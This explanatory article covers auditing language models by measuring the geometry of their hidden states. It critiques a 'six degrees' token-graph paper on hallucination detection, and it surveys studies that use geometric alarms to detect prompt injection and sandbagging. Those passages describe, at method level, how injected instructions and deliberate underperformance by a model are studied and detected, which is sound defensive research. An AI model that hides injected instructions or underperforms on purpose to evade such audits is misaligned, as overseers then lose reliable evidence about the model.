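# Auditing the geometry of language models' hidden representations, and the limits that closed models set

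## Hidden representations and what it means to audit them

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next piece of text is. To do this, it produces long intermediate lists of numbers, which researchers call hidden representations because ordinary users never see them. Each list can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Many such points form a cloud, and researchers can measure its shape by checking how close together the points lie, whether they form clusters or loops, and in how many directions they spread.

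Some researchers now propose using these measurements as alarms for hallucination, prompt injection and sandbagging. A model hallucinates when it makes claims that are false or that its source material does not support. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model processes. A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability. An outside auditor could use such alarms only if the shape of the cloud tracks the problem in question and the auditor can obtain the numbers.

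### From a sentence to a table of numbers

A language model first cuts a sentence such as "The river bank flooded" into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. If each word here is one token, the number of tokens, N, is 4. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or list, of d numbers. At this point "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or savings.

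The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two components that each layer contains in a transformer, the standard design for language models. The first, attention, computes a weighted mixture of information from the token's own position and the positions before it, and adds the result to the token's vector. The second, a feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately and adds that result too. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line:

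$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The hidden state $h_\ell$ is the vector that the model holds for one token after layer $\ell$. Each layer adds to this vector without changing its dimension, $d$.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The hidden state of "bank" can include information from "river", which can make it differ from the hidden state of "bank" in a sentence about loans. It cannot include information from "flooded", which comes after "bank". Only the last token's hidden state can draw on the entire sentence. After the final layer, the model rescales this hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

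At any one layer, the hidden states of the sentence form a table with N rows and d columns. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, has 28 layers according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists its vector length as 1,536. The four-token sentence therefore gives 6,144 numbers per layer and 178,176 across the embeddings and all 28 layers, while someone who asks the model to continue the sentence sees only a word.

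### Two kinds of point cloud

Papers on the geometry of language models use phrases like "the representation space" for quite different sets of points, which causes much confusion. The two most common sets need separate names.

A token cloud is the set of hidden states of all tokens of one text at one layer. The four rows of the table above form one, and a long document's cloud might have a thousand rows. An auditor can use a token cloud to check whether a generated answer lies near the source passage it came with, or whether a prompt has an unusual shape. The text has to be long enough to have a measurable shape. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) kept only texts of at least 1,024 tokens for their main analysis and cut each to exactly that length, so that differences in length could not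 bias the estimates.

A prompt cloud is a set of hidden states, one from the last token of each of many different prompts. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token because it encodes the model's combined representation of everything before it. At each layer, the paper compares the shapes of 64 samples of 4,096 hidden states from clean prompts with those of 64 samples of the same size from prompts with an injected task. This comparison tests whether the model represents attacks, as a group, differently from ordinary requests. An auditor can't use it to classify a single suspicious prompt, because one prompt gives only one point, which has no shape to compare.

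The choice between a token cloud and a prompt cloud can reverse a finding. Viswanathan and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the points vary locally, before and after shuffling the order of the tokens. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, shuffling raised the peak intrinsic dimension of the token clouds but lowered that of a prompt cloud built from 2,244 texts, with a 20-token passage from each. Typical intrinsic dimensions also differ, on the order of 10 for token clouds and 40 for prompt clouds.

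Other papers study different clouds. *Less is More* (2025) pools tokens from a whole corpus and has to sample them because the full set can contain millions of vectors. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) studies proteins and images, and averages all the vectors of a sequence into a single point. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) studies the fixed embeddings of a 32,016-token vocabulary, before any sentence enters the model. These differences are easy to miss. Viswanathan and colleagues carefully separate token clouds from last-token clouds, but they cite the protein and image paper as last-token work.

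### Closeness, graphs and classifiers

Nearly all of these measurements start from some notion of how close two hidden states are. A toy example with d = 2 illustrates the two usual notions. Let the hidden states be (5, 0) for "The", (4, 3) for "river", (3, 4) for "bank" and (0, 5) for "flooded".

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. For "river" and "bank" it is √((4 − 3)² + (3 − 4)²) = √2, or about 1.41. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, regardless of their lengths. It multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the results and divides the sum by the product of the two lengths, which here gives (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

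Doubling the vector for "bank" to (6, 8) leaves its cosine similarity to "river" at 0.96 but increases the distance to about 5.39. The two measures can therefore rank a token's neighbours differently. For vectors of length 1 they always give the same ranking, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. Real hidden states vary in length, so results based on one measure may not hold for the other.

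In a graph of tokens, each token is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if they count as close. A common rule is to draw an edge between two tokens when their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold τ. *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?* (Sayeedi, 2026) applies this rule to paragraphs of 150 to 300 tokens. A path is a chain of edges from one node to another, and its length is the number of edges, or hops. Two nodes are connected if some path joins them.

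With the original four vectors and τ = 0.75, the graph has three edges: "The" to "river" (0.8), "river" to "bank" (0.96) and "bank" to "flooded" (0.8). These edges form a path from "The" to "flooded", although the cosine similarity between those two tokens is 0. A path therefore doesn't prove that the tokens at its ends have anything in common. With τ = 0.9, only the edge between "river" and "bank" remains, so whether "The" and "flooded" are connected depends on the threshold the researcher picks.

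A linear probe is a simple classifier that doesn't use neighbours or paths. It multiplies each of the d numbers in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. With weights 1 and −1, the four toy tokens score 5, 1, −1 and −5, and a cut-off of 0 puts "The" and "river" on one side and "bank" and "flooded" on the other. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples, such as hidden states from clean and poisoned prompts. A probe on vectors of length 4,096 has 4,096 weights, enough to fit a small set of labels by chance, so researchers should judge it only on examples outside the training set.

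To compare scores, many papers report each one's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counted as half. If three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three accurate ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the hallucinated answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly.

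### What would count as audit evidence

An audit based on measurements of a model tests a stated claim about that model and is done by someone independent of its developer. The claim might be that a filter catches injected instructions, or that a model does not deliberately underperform in safety tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for a systematic examination of a company's records, technology and practices as well as its claims. It reserves "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. Geometry could contribute to verification at most, because, as the paper warns, tests of a model in isolation cannot settle whether a company as a whole manages its risks.

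Even for that narrower job, an auditor needs an error rate measured under conditions like those of actual use, not just a striking difference between two clouds. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the intrinsic dimension at every layer and separated malicious from benign prompts with 90 to 94% accuracy, on sets with 3,000 prompts of each kind. In live traffic, far fewer than half of the prompts are malicious. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks, a detector that is right 90% of the time on both kinds catches 90 attacks and raises 990 false alarms, so only one alarm in twelve is real. An AUROC doesn't show this problem, because it involves no cut-off and doesn't depend on how rare attacks are.

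The measurement should also be compared with simpler methods, and the result depends heavily on which ones a paper picks. The same classifier easily beat two commercial-style safety filters, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, on all three of the paper's datasets. Against a classifier built on entropy, the average uncertainty in the predictions that can be decoded from each layer, it lost on two datasets (0.94 against 0.96 and 0.90 against 0.98) and won clearly on the third (0.92 against 0.65). In the injection study by Fay and colleagues, the topological features separated clean from poisoned samples perfectly. But a standard linear classifier on the raw hidden states of Mistral 7B, another open model, reached at least 99.5% at every layer they compared, and it needed only one prompt at a time, while the topological method used 4,096. Fay and colleagues therefore value the topology mainly for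 describing how the two groups differ. That is a reasonable scientific aim, but an auditor who only wants to catch attacks would choose the linear classifier.

Other people must also be able to repeat the result. Brundage and colleagues ask for audit procedures that are automated, transparent and reproducible wherever feasible. Viswanathan and colleagues come close to this by publishing their code and using public texts and models. The code would not be much use without the models, since a second team has to produce the same hidden states before it can check anything computed from them.

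When a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and record its hidden states. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, describes a setting named `output_hidden_states` that returns them directly. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through an interface (API) that the developer controls. Sayeedi concedes that token graphs cannot be built for models behind proprietary APIs, because outsiders cannot access the hidden states.

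One company may offer both open-weight and closed models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists seven open-weight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and two that customers could reach only through an API, Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus. An auditor could measure hidden states at every layer of the seven open-weight models but could not get any from the other two. The auditor also could not assume that the findings apply to the API models, because those use a different architecture, a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network.

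The studies described above of token and prompt clouds in language models all used open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Brundage and colleagues designed their audits for the most capable systems, especially those with closed weights, whose hidden states outsiders cannot record.

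## Token proximity graphs

A token proximity graph turns the token cloud of one text into a network, which lets an auditor check whether a chain of similar hidden states links two tokens. In symbols, the threshold rule gives each pair of tokens i and j a 1 (an edge) or a 0 (no edge) in an N-by-N table:

$$A_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h_i, h_j) > \tau \text{ and } i \neq j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

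A 250-token text has 250 × 249 / 2 = 31,125 pairs of tokens. The threshold τ reduces each pair's cosine to an edge or no edge, so a cosine just below τ has the same effect as a cosine of zero.

Breadth-first search then finds the shortest path between two chosen tokens. It starts at one token and visits all its neighbours, which are one hop away, then their neighbours, two hops away, and so on until it reaches the other token or runs out of new ones. If it runs out, no path exists, and researchers set the distance to infinity.

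Suppose that among four tokens, A and B have a cosine of 0.85, B and C have 0.82, C and D have 0.80, and every other pair is below 0.7. At τ = 0.81 the graph has two edges, A–B and B–C. A search from A reaches B in one hop and C in two, then stops, because the cosine between C and D is 0.01 below τ. At τ = 0.79, with the same text and model, the graph also has the edge C–D, and the search reaches D in three hops.

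Lowering τ can only add edges, so for a fixed set of token pairs, the connectivity rate cannot fall and no existing path can get longer. The average path length can still rise because researchers usually compute it over connected pairs alone. At τ = 0.81, the toy graph has three connected pairs, with an average distance of (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.33 hops. At τ = 0.79, all six pairs are connected and the average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 6 = 1.67. The sparser graph has a lower average only because the calculation excludes its three unconnected pairs.

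### The "six degrees" experiments

Sayeedi's August 2026 paper takes its title from the idea that a chain of about six acquaintances links any two people on Earth. Its two main claims are that the deep layers of a language model organise a text into a "small-world" network, where six hops or fewer connect even unrelated concepts, and that hallucinated answers break these paths.

Sayeedi tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model trained mostly on synthetic, textbook-like data, on 1,000 paragraphs of 150 to 300 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In each paragraph, a separate embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, picked as anchors the two words whose embeddings had the lowest cosine similarity. Each anchor had to be longer than three letters, and the two had to be at least 20 tokens apart. Using an outside model is a sensible precaution because it keeps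 the model under study from influencing which words count as unrelated.

For each paragraph, Sayeedi built graphs at layer 2 and at a deep layer, moved τ from 0.75 to 0.91 in steps of 0.02 and searched for a path between the anchors. The connectivity rate is the share of paragraphs in which a path exists. At layer 2 it was about 0% at every threshold. These are the results for the deep layers:

| τ | Connectivity rate, Qwen2.5-1.5B (layer 24) | Connectivity rate, Phi-3-Mini (layer 30) | Average hops, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average hops, Phi-3-Mini |
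|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 12.3% | none | 4.93 |
| 0.83 | 2.0% | 25.8% | 6.00 | 4.19 |
| 0.81 | 7.5% | 42.0% | 4.93 | 3.60 |
| 0.79 | 15.5% | 52.1% | 4.42 | 2.95 |
| 0.77 | 30.0% | 58.9% | 4.40 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 48.5% | 64.2% | 4.34 | 2.16 |

Sayeedi describes this as a sudden phase transition, at τ = 0.81 for Qwen and 0.85 for Phi-3. In random graph theory, a phase transition is the abrupt appearance of one component that holds a large share of all nodes. Showing this would require tracking the size of the largest component in each graph, but Sayeedi reports only whether the two anchor words in each text were connected. The connection rates also climb fairly steadily, and at Qwen's supposed transition point, more than nine in ten paragraphs still have no path between the anchors.

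The average path lengths include only the connected texts. Qwen's average of 6.00 hops at τ = 0.83 comes from 2% of the paragraphs, or about 20 texts. Unless every one of those paths has exactly six hops, some are longer than the supposed six-hop limit.

With τ fixed at 0.81, Qwen's connectivity rate rose with depth, from 0% at layer 4 to 0.8% at layer 12, 12.3% at layer 16, 44.7% at layer 22 and 92.4% at layer 24. The average path shrank from 7.91 hops at layer 16 to 3.42 at layer 24. In another test, Sayeedi raised the minimum separation between the anchors from 10 to 250 tokens. Connectivity in the deep layer fell only from 95.8% to 88.6%. The average path, which Sayeedi calls "remarkably stable", grew by 38%, from 3.84 to 5.31 hops.

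### Numbers that do not fit together

For layer 24 of Qwen at τ = 0.81, the threshold sweep gives a connectivity rate of 7.5%, but the layer comparison gives 92.4%. Sayeedi mentions no change of texts or anchors between the two. A slightly different threshold can't explain the gap, because connectivity can only rise as τ falls and the sweep reaches only 48.5% at τ = 0.75. If the sweep is right, most of these word pairs are unconnected in the deep layer, and the paper's main claim fails for Qwen. If the layer comparison is right, the phase transition that Sayeedi reads from the sweep is in the wrong place.

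The same two values, 92.4% and 3.42 hops, appear in the hallucination test, which used different texts and a different way of choosing anchors. A copying error seems at least as likely as two separate measurements agreeing to three digits by chance, and determining which happened would require the raw data.

The distance between the anchors is also unclear. The method section sets a minimum of 20 tokens, but the heading of the sweep's results gives a minimum of 200, and the text gives an average of 246. Two tokens picked at random from a 300-token text are about 100 tokens apart on average, so a minimum of 20 is unlikely to produce an average of 246. A minimum of 200 could, but it would exclude every paragraph of 200 tokens or fewer, so the sample would no longer match the description. The limitations section mentions models of up to 8 billion parameters, but the paper reports results for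 only the two small ones.

The paper's connectivity rates are therefore not established facts about Qwen2.5-1.5B, though its underlying idea may still be right.

### Short paths do not make a small world

Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, who formalised small-world networks in 1998, required two properties. Paths between nodes must be short, and the neighbours of a node must often be neighbours of each other, as friends of the same person often know each other. The clustering coefficient measures the tendency of neighbours to be joined. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, give the standard formula for a single node:

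$$C_i = \frac{2e_i}{d_i(d_i - 1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node i, and $e_i$ is the number of edges among those neighbours. The graph's coefficient is the average over all nodes, counting any node with fewer than two neighbours as 0. In the toy graph at τ = 0.79, B's neighbours are A and C. No edge joins them, so B's coefficient is 0. An edge between A and C would raise it to 1.

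Sayeedi names both properties in the background section but reports no clustering coefficient. The paper instead treats a high connectivity rate with short paths as proof of a small world, and a random graph would pass that test too. Take 250 nodes and join random pairs until each node has three neighbours on average, which takes 375 edges. From any node, a search reaches about 3 nodes in one hop, 9 in two and 27 in three. It runs out of new nodes when 3 multiplied by itself L times reaches about 250, so the typical path length is

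$$L \approx \frac{\ln 250}{\ln 3} \approx 5.0$$

That is almost the same as the sweep's 4.93 hops. Standard random-graph theory also predicts that the largest component holds about 94% of the nodes, so that nearly nine in ten random pairs are connected by a path, compared with 7.5% in the sweep. With five neighbours per node, the typical path falls to about 3.4 hops and about 99% of pairs are connected, which roughly matches the figures in the layer comparison. Paths of six hops or fewer are easy to get in a graph this small. Judging whether the observed paths are unusually short requires the mean degree (the average number of neighbours per node), which Sayeedi does not give.

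A short path is also weak evidence that its two ends are similar. At τ = 0.81, an edge allows an angle of up to about 35.9 degrees between two hidden states, so five hops can cover about 179.5 degrees, enough to join vectors that point in almost opposite directions. Sayeedi illustrates the method with a five-hop path from "mosquito" to "jailbreak" through words such as "virus", and interprets it as a conceptual bridge that the model uses in reasoning. The graph gives no evidence that the model follows such a path. Attention lets a token draw directly on any earlier token within a single layer, so information does not need to pass through a chain of similar words.

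The contrast between early and deep layers may have a simpler explanation. In some layers, hidden states point in similar directions whatever the tokens mean, an effect known as anisotropy. This raises cosines overall, so a fixed threshold produces more edges. The jump from 0% to 92.4% could therefore reflect a general rise in cosines with no change in how the tokens are arranged relative to one another. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in their own graphs by keeping a fixed share of the most similar pairs, so every graph of a given size has the same number of edges.

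Reporting the clustering coefficient would help, but only alongside a suitable null model. If two tokens each have a cosine above 0.81 with a third, their cosine with each other must be at least 2 × 0.81² − 1, or about 0.31. Neighbours of the same token are therefore never very far apart, which tends to raise clustering in any graph built from cosines, including one built from random vectors.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) shows how much the choice of null model matters. Hu linked tokens by the cosine similarity of their input embeddings, using the whole vocabularies of six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. In the resulting graphs, a few tokens had very many neighbours, which network researchers often take as a sign of meaningful organisation. A null model made of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings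 produced a comparable pattern.

The real embeddings did differ in how fragmented their graphs were. At the same mean degree, the largest component held 2 to 13% of the tokens in the real models, compared with 17 to 55% for the random vectors and 36 to 83% when Hu shuffled the values of each dimension independently among the tokens. The difference remained when Hu merged tokens that differ only in capital letters or surrounding spaces. Comparing the real graphs only with graphs whose edges were placed at random would not have shown which features came from training and which came from the general shape of the embedding cloud.

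Hu's results also give a reason to look at the tokens along a path. In all six models, at least 99 of the 100 tokens with the most neighbours contain no letter or digit. They are mostly brackets, semicolons and quotation marks joined to line breaks. Hidden states might behave differently from input embeddings, but Sayeedi doesn't report which tokens the paths pass through. This omission matters because Sayeedi rejects graphs built from attention weights on the grounds that attention concentrates on punctuation and other tokens with little meaning.

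Older work on word graphs shows that clustering and short paths don't always go together. *Inducing Language Networks from Continuous Space Word Representations* (2014) joined frequent words to their nearest neighbours in an embedding space. The resulting graphs were far more clustered than random graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges, but their average paths were considerably longer. By contrast, *From the New World of Word Embeddings* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found both high clustering and short paths among the input embeddings of language models. The larger models had longer paths and a weaker small-world effect.

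Input embeddings come before the first layer, so if Liu and colleagues are right, a small-world network does not require deep layers. Sayeedi presents deep layers as the only source of such a network. Both findings could still be true, because Liu and colleagues' graphs cover a vocabulary and Sayeedi's cover the tokens of a single text.

### The hallucination test

The most interesting claim for an auditor is that broken paths reveal hallucinations. Sayeedi tested it on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages relevant to a question and the model is supposed to answer from them. The prompts followed the templates of the RAGognize dataset. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026, *RAGognizer*) built that dataset from Wikipedia facts with references dated after May 23, 2024, so the models they used could not have learned these facts in training. An "answerable" prompt includes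 the passage with the answer, and an "unanswerable" one contains only passages on similar subjects.

In each graph, Sayeedi looked for paths from an entity in the supplied passages to the corresponding entity in the model's answer, again at τ = 0.81. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the connectivity rate was 92.4% on answerable prompts and 14.8% on unanswerable ones, and average path lengths were 3.42 and 8.75 hops. For Phi-3-Mini, the rates were 96.1% and 18.2%, and the average path lengths were 2.81 and 7.33 hops. A classifier based on connectivity and path length reached an AUROC of 0.89 on Qwen's answers. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's words are under the model, reached 0.74, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with the passages, reached 0.68.

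Sayeedi calls the method "zero-shot" and "training-free", but the appendix describes a support vector machine, a classifier that has to learn from labelled examples. The threshold also needed tuning. The AUROC was about 0.55 at thresholds below 0.60, peaked at a threshold of 0.81 and dropped quickly above 0.85. The paper does not describe a separate set of examples for choosing the threshold. If Sayeedi picked the best one using the same examples as the final evaluation, the reported score of 0.89 is too high.

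The labels are a bigger problem. In Sayeedi's results, answerable prompts are labeled factual and unanswerable ones hallucinated, but a model can misread a passage that contains the answer, and it can decline to answer when the passage is missing. Ridder and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B hallucinated on 43% of answerable prompts and 71% of unanswerable ones. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, hallucinated on 8% of answerable prompts and only 3% of unanswerable ones, so its supposedly factual group has the higher hallucination rate. On a set with equal numbers of both prompts, the labels would be right about 64% of the time for Llama-2-7B and, slightly below chance, 47% for Qwen3-4B.

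RAGognize does have labels for individual tokens, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced by comparing each answer with the supplied passages. They cover the answers of four models, none of which Sayeedi tested, and the paper describes no new labelling for the answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B or Phi-3-Mini. The reported AUROC is a clue to what the classifier learned. A simple detector could flag an answer whenever no path exists. Given one unanswerable and one answerable prompt, and using Qwen's rates, it would rank the pair correctly 78.7% of the time (0.852 × 0.924) and give both the same score 20.2% of the time. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.888.

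The match with 0.89 suggests that the test separated types of prompt, and that path length added nothing beyond whether a path existed. The evidence is not conclusive, because the same rule would give a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.85 on balanced data, whereas Sayeedi reports 0.86 and 0.82. Even a perfect separation of prompt types would show only that the graph differs when the passages contain the answer. That difference could come simply from a repeated name. In an answerable prompt, the correct name usually appears in both the passages and the answer, and two occurrences of the same word are likely to have similar hidden states. ROUGE-L is a poor check for this because it compares the whole answer with the passages and gives the name no special weight.

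Qwen3-4B declined to answer 45% of the balanced prompts in Ridder and colleagues' tests, where a perfect system would decline 50%. A refusal may name no entity, and Sayeedi does not explain what then serves as the second anchor. Under the prompt-type labels, a correct refusal would also count as a hallucination.

There are stronger competitors than perplexity and ROUGE-L. Ridder and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 on RAGognize for Lookback Lens, a classifier trained on attention patterns, and 0.83 for MiniCheck-7B, which reads only the text and so needs no access to the model that wrote it. These scores come from different answers than Sayeedi's, so they don't show which method is best. Testing on one dataset is also not enough. LettuceDetect, another text-only detector, scored 0.92 on RAGTruth, the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.66 on RAGognize.

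### Related graph methods

Several other groups have built graphs from the internals of language models, usually with something other than tokens as nodes. Huang and colleagues used attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention component of each layer, and joined heads whose activity varied together across questions. They calculated a small-world index, which multiplies two ratios:

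$$\text{SWI} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{rand}}} \times \frac{E}{E_{\text{rand}}}$$

C is the clustering coefficient, and E is the global efficiency, the average of 1/distance over all pairs of nodes, with unconnected pairs counted as 0. The denominators are values from randomised graphs in which every node keeps its number of neighbours. Global efficiency avoids the misleading averages of the six-degrees sweep. When D joins the rest of the toy graph, efficiency rises as it should, from 0.42 at τ = 0.81 to 0.72 at τ = 0.79, even though the average path over connected pairs gets longer.

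Huang and colleagues found that a higher index went with better prediction of the correct answers to reasoning problems, both across six open models and over the training of another. They then used related graph scores to decide which parts of a model to prune, and their pruned models predicted text better than those pruned by competing methods. The pruning result is more than a correlation, but it is evidence about attention heads and not directly about chains of tokens.

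*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses individual neurons as nodes and includes a proof-of-concept hallucination detector. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies similar graphs to models that also process images. Its graph-based classifiers beat simple ones given only averaged word vectors of the question and answer, so the graphs contain information beyond word choice. The paper presents this result as evidence that the graphs are informative and does not offer them as a competitive detector. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* links learned features that are active together, using 16,384 features per layer in two small versions of Google's Gemma 3, and reports that the resulting graphs have small-world structure.

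*CHORD* (2026) is closer to token proximity graphs. It detects hallucinations with graphs of selected answer tokens' hidden states. Weighted edges join every pair of tokens, so no threshold is needed, but connectivity is meaningless because every graph is connected. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) takes its edges from attention weights instead.

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) builds its graphs from the text with an outside embedding model, so it needs no hidden states and could include GPT-4, a closed model, among the six models whose answers it studied. Human annotators had marked the hallucinated passages in each of the 5,767 answers. The share of answers with a hallucination ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. Because the rates differ so much, a detector tested on all the answers together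 could score well just by recognising which model wrote each one, so researchers need to report results for each model separately.

### What a sound replication would report

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Sayeedi's experiments, a reply to them or a revised version. A replication would first have to establish whether the connectivity rate for Qwen's layer 24 is 7.5%, 92.4% or something else, using code, a list of texts and anchor positions that others can inspect. It should report the mean degree and the size of the largest component for every layer and threshold, so that readers can tell a change in structure from a change in the number of edges. It should also repeat the comparison between layers with the number of edges held equal.

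Testing the small-world claim requires comparing each graph's clustering coefficient and global efficiency with those of two null models, one with randomly rewired edges and one built from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states. The experiment also needs pairs of related words. If "mosquito" is as many hops from "malaria" as from "jailbreak", path length does not track meaning. Removing punctuation tokens from the graph and searching again would show whether the paths depend on them.

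In another test worth copying, Hu rotated every input embedding of Qwen3-8B by the same small angle, keeping a cosine of 0.99 with the original. Rotating each embedding away from its neighbours removed 92% of the graph's edges, yet the model still wrote fluently. If hidden-state graphs are as fragile, a harmless model update could set off an alarm based on a fixed threshold, and a developer could change the measurement without changing the model's behaviour much.

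For hallucination, the cleanest comparison is between accurate and hallucinated answers to answerable prompts alone, since the passages contain the answer in both cases. RAGognize has 2,315 answerable questions, and its four annotated models all have open weights, so a researcher could feed the stored prompts and answers back through them and record the hidden states. At a hallucination rate of 43%, Llama-2-7B alone would supply roughly 1,000 hallucinated answers. The labels would need more human checking first, because Ridder and colleagues had one person verify only 100 of the 18,492 responses, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 95.4%.

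The researcher should choose τ on one set of questions and report the AUROC on another, then repeat the test on a second dataset without changing τ. The graph would have to beat both a linear probe on the same hidden states and a rule that takes much less compute, which checks whether the name in the answer appears anywhere in the supplied passages.

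## What closeness between hidden states measures

Each edge in a token proximity graph is based on the assumption that two tokens with similar hidden states are related in meaning. Sayeedi mentions that hidden states become more anisotropic in deep layers, but still treats high cosine similarity as semantic closeness and reports no correction for anisotropy. Hidden states contain a lot of information about meaning, but raw cosine similarity also reflects offsets that tokens share regardless of meaning.

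### How a shared vector can join every token

Suppose that each hidden state in a text is the sum of a vector m, the same for all tokens, and an individual part. Suppose also that the individual parts all have length r and are at right angles to m and to one another, so the tokens have nothing in common except m. Multiplying two different hidden states entry by entry and adding up the results then gives |m|², because all the other terms are zero. Each hidden state has a squared length of |m|² + r², so

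$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{|m|^2}{|m|^2 + r^2}$$

Every pair of hidden states has the same cosine, equal to the shared vector's fraction of the squared length. If that fraction is 80%, every cosine is 0.80 and the graph at τ = 0.81 has no edges. If it is 82%, the graph connects every pair of tokens, although their individual parts are as unrelated as before.

Individual parts that point in random directions are only roughly at right angles. For vectors of length 1,536, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosines between them scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.026. For a 250-token text at τ = 0.81, this gives approximately the following graphs:

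| Shared fraction | Edges (of 31,125 pairs) | Average neighbours per token |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0 | 0 |
| 79% | 3 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 780 | 6.2 |
| 81% | 15,600 | 125 |
| 82% | 30,700 | 245 |

Between 79% and 80%, the graph goes from almost empty to almost fully connected. With six neighbours per token, random-graph theory predicts that a path connects more than 99% of token pairs, typically in about three hops. Meaningless vectors can therefore produce both an abrupt jump in connectivity and short paths, much like those in Sayeedi's comparison of layers.

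### Anisotropy in real models

In this simple model, the average cosine between random tokens equals the shared fraction, so the shared fraction is easy to check. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this average in three early language models, using random words from different sentences. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 in layer 12, the last. When Ethayarajh subtracted each layer's average from the similarities in that layer, words from the same sentence were no more similar in GPT-2 than words picked at random.

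Newer models show the same effect. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) tested 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters on text in ten languages. It reports averages above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model and as high as 0.99 in Qwen3, although one model dipped to 0.57 partway through. In four of the five model families, the average rose quickly after the input, stayed high through most layers and dropped sharply in the last two. Some of the effect is present before the first layer, since *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found mostly positive cosines between input embeddings in almost all the models it covered.

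The figures also depend on whether the cloud contains tokens from one prompt or the last tokens of different prompts. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports average cosines between the last tokens of different prompts of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 in Pythia, with little change from layer to layer. Viswanathan and colleagues had found that cosines between tokens of the same prompt rise through Llama's layers. The 2026 paper describes this rise as unsurprising because the tokens of one prompt influence each other. The similarity between these tokens may therefore partly reflect the topic of the text.

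This does not prove that anisotropy caused Sayeedi's jump. If Qwen2.5-1.5B behaved like Qwen3, graphs at τ = 0.81 would already be nearly complete in the middle layers, but Sayeedi reports a connectivity rate of 0.8% at layer 12. The two models may differ, or one of the measurements may be wrong. Publishing each layer's average cosine with its connectivity rate would do much to settle the question.

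### A few coordinates can dominate

The cosine between two hidden states is a sum of terms, one for each coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this to find which coordinates make the average cosines so high. They ran 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia through four models whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6%.

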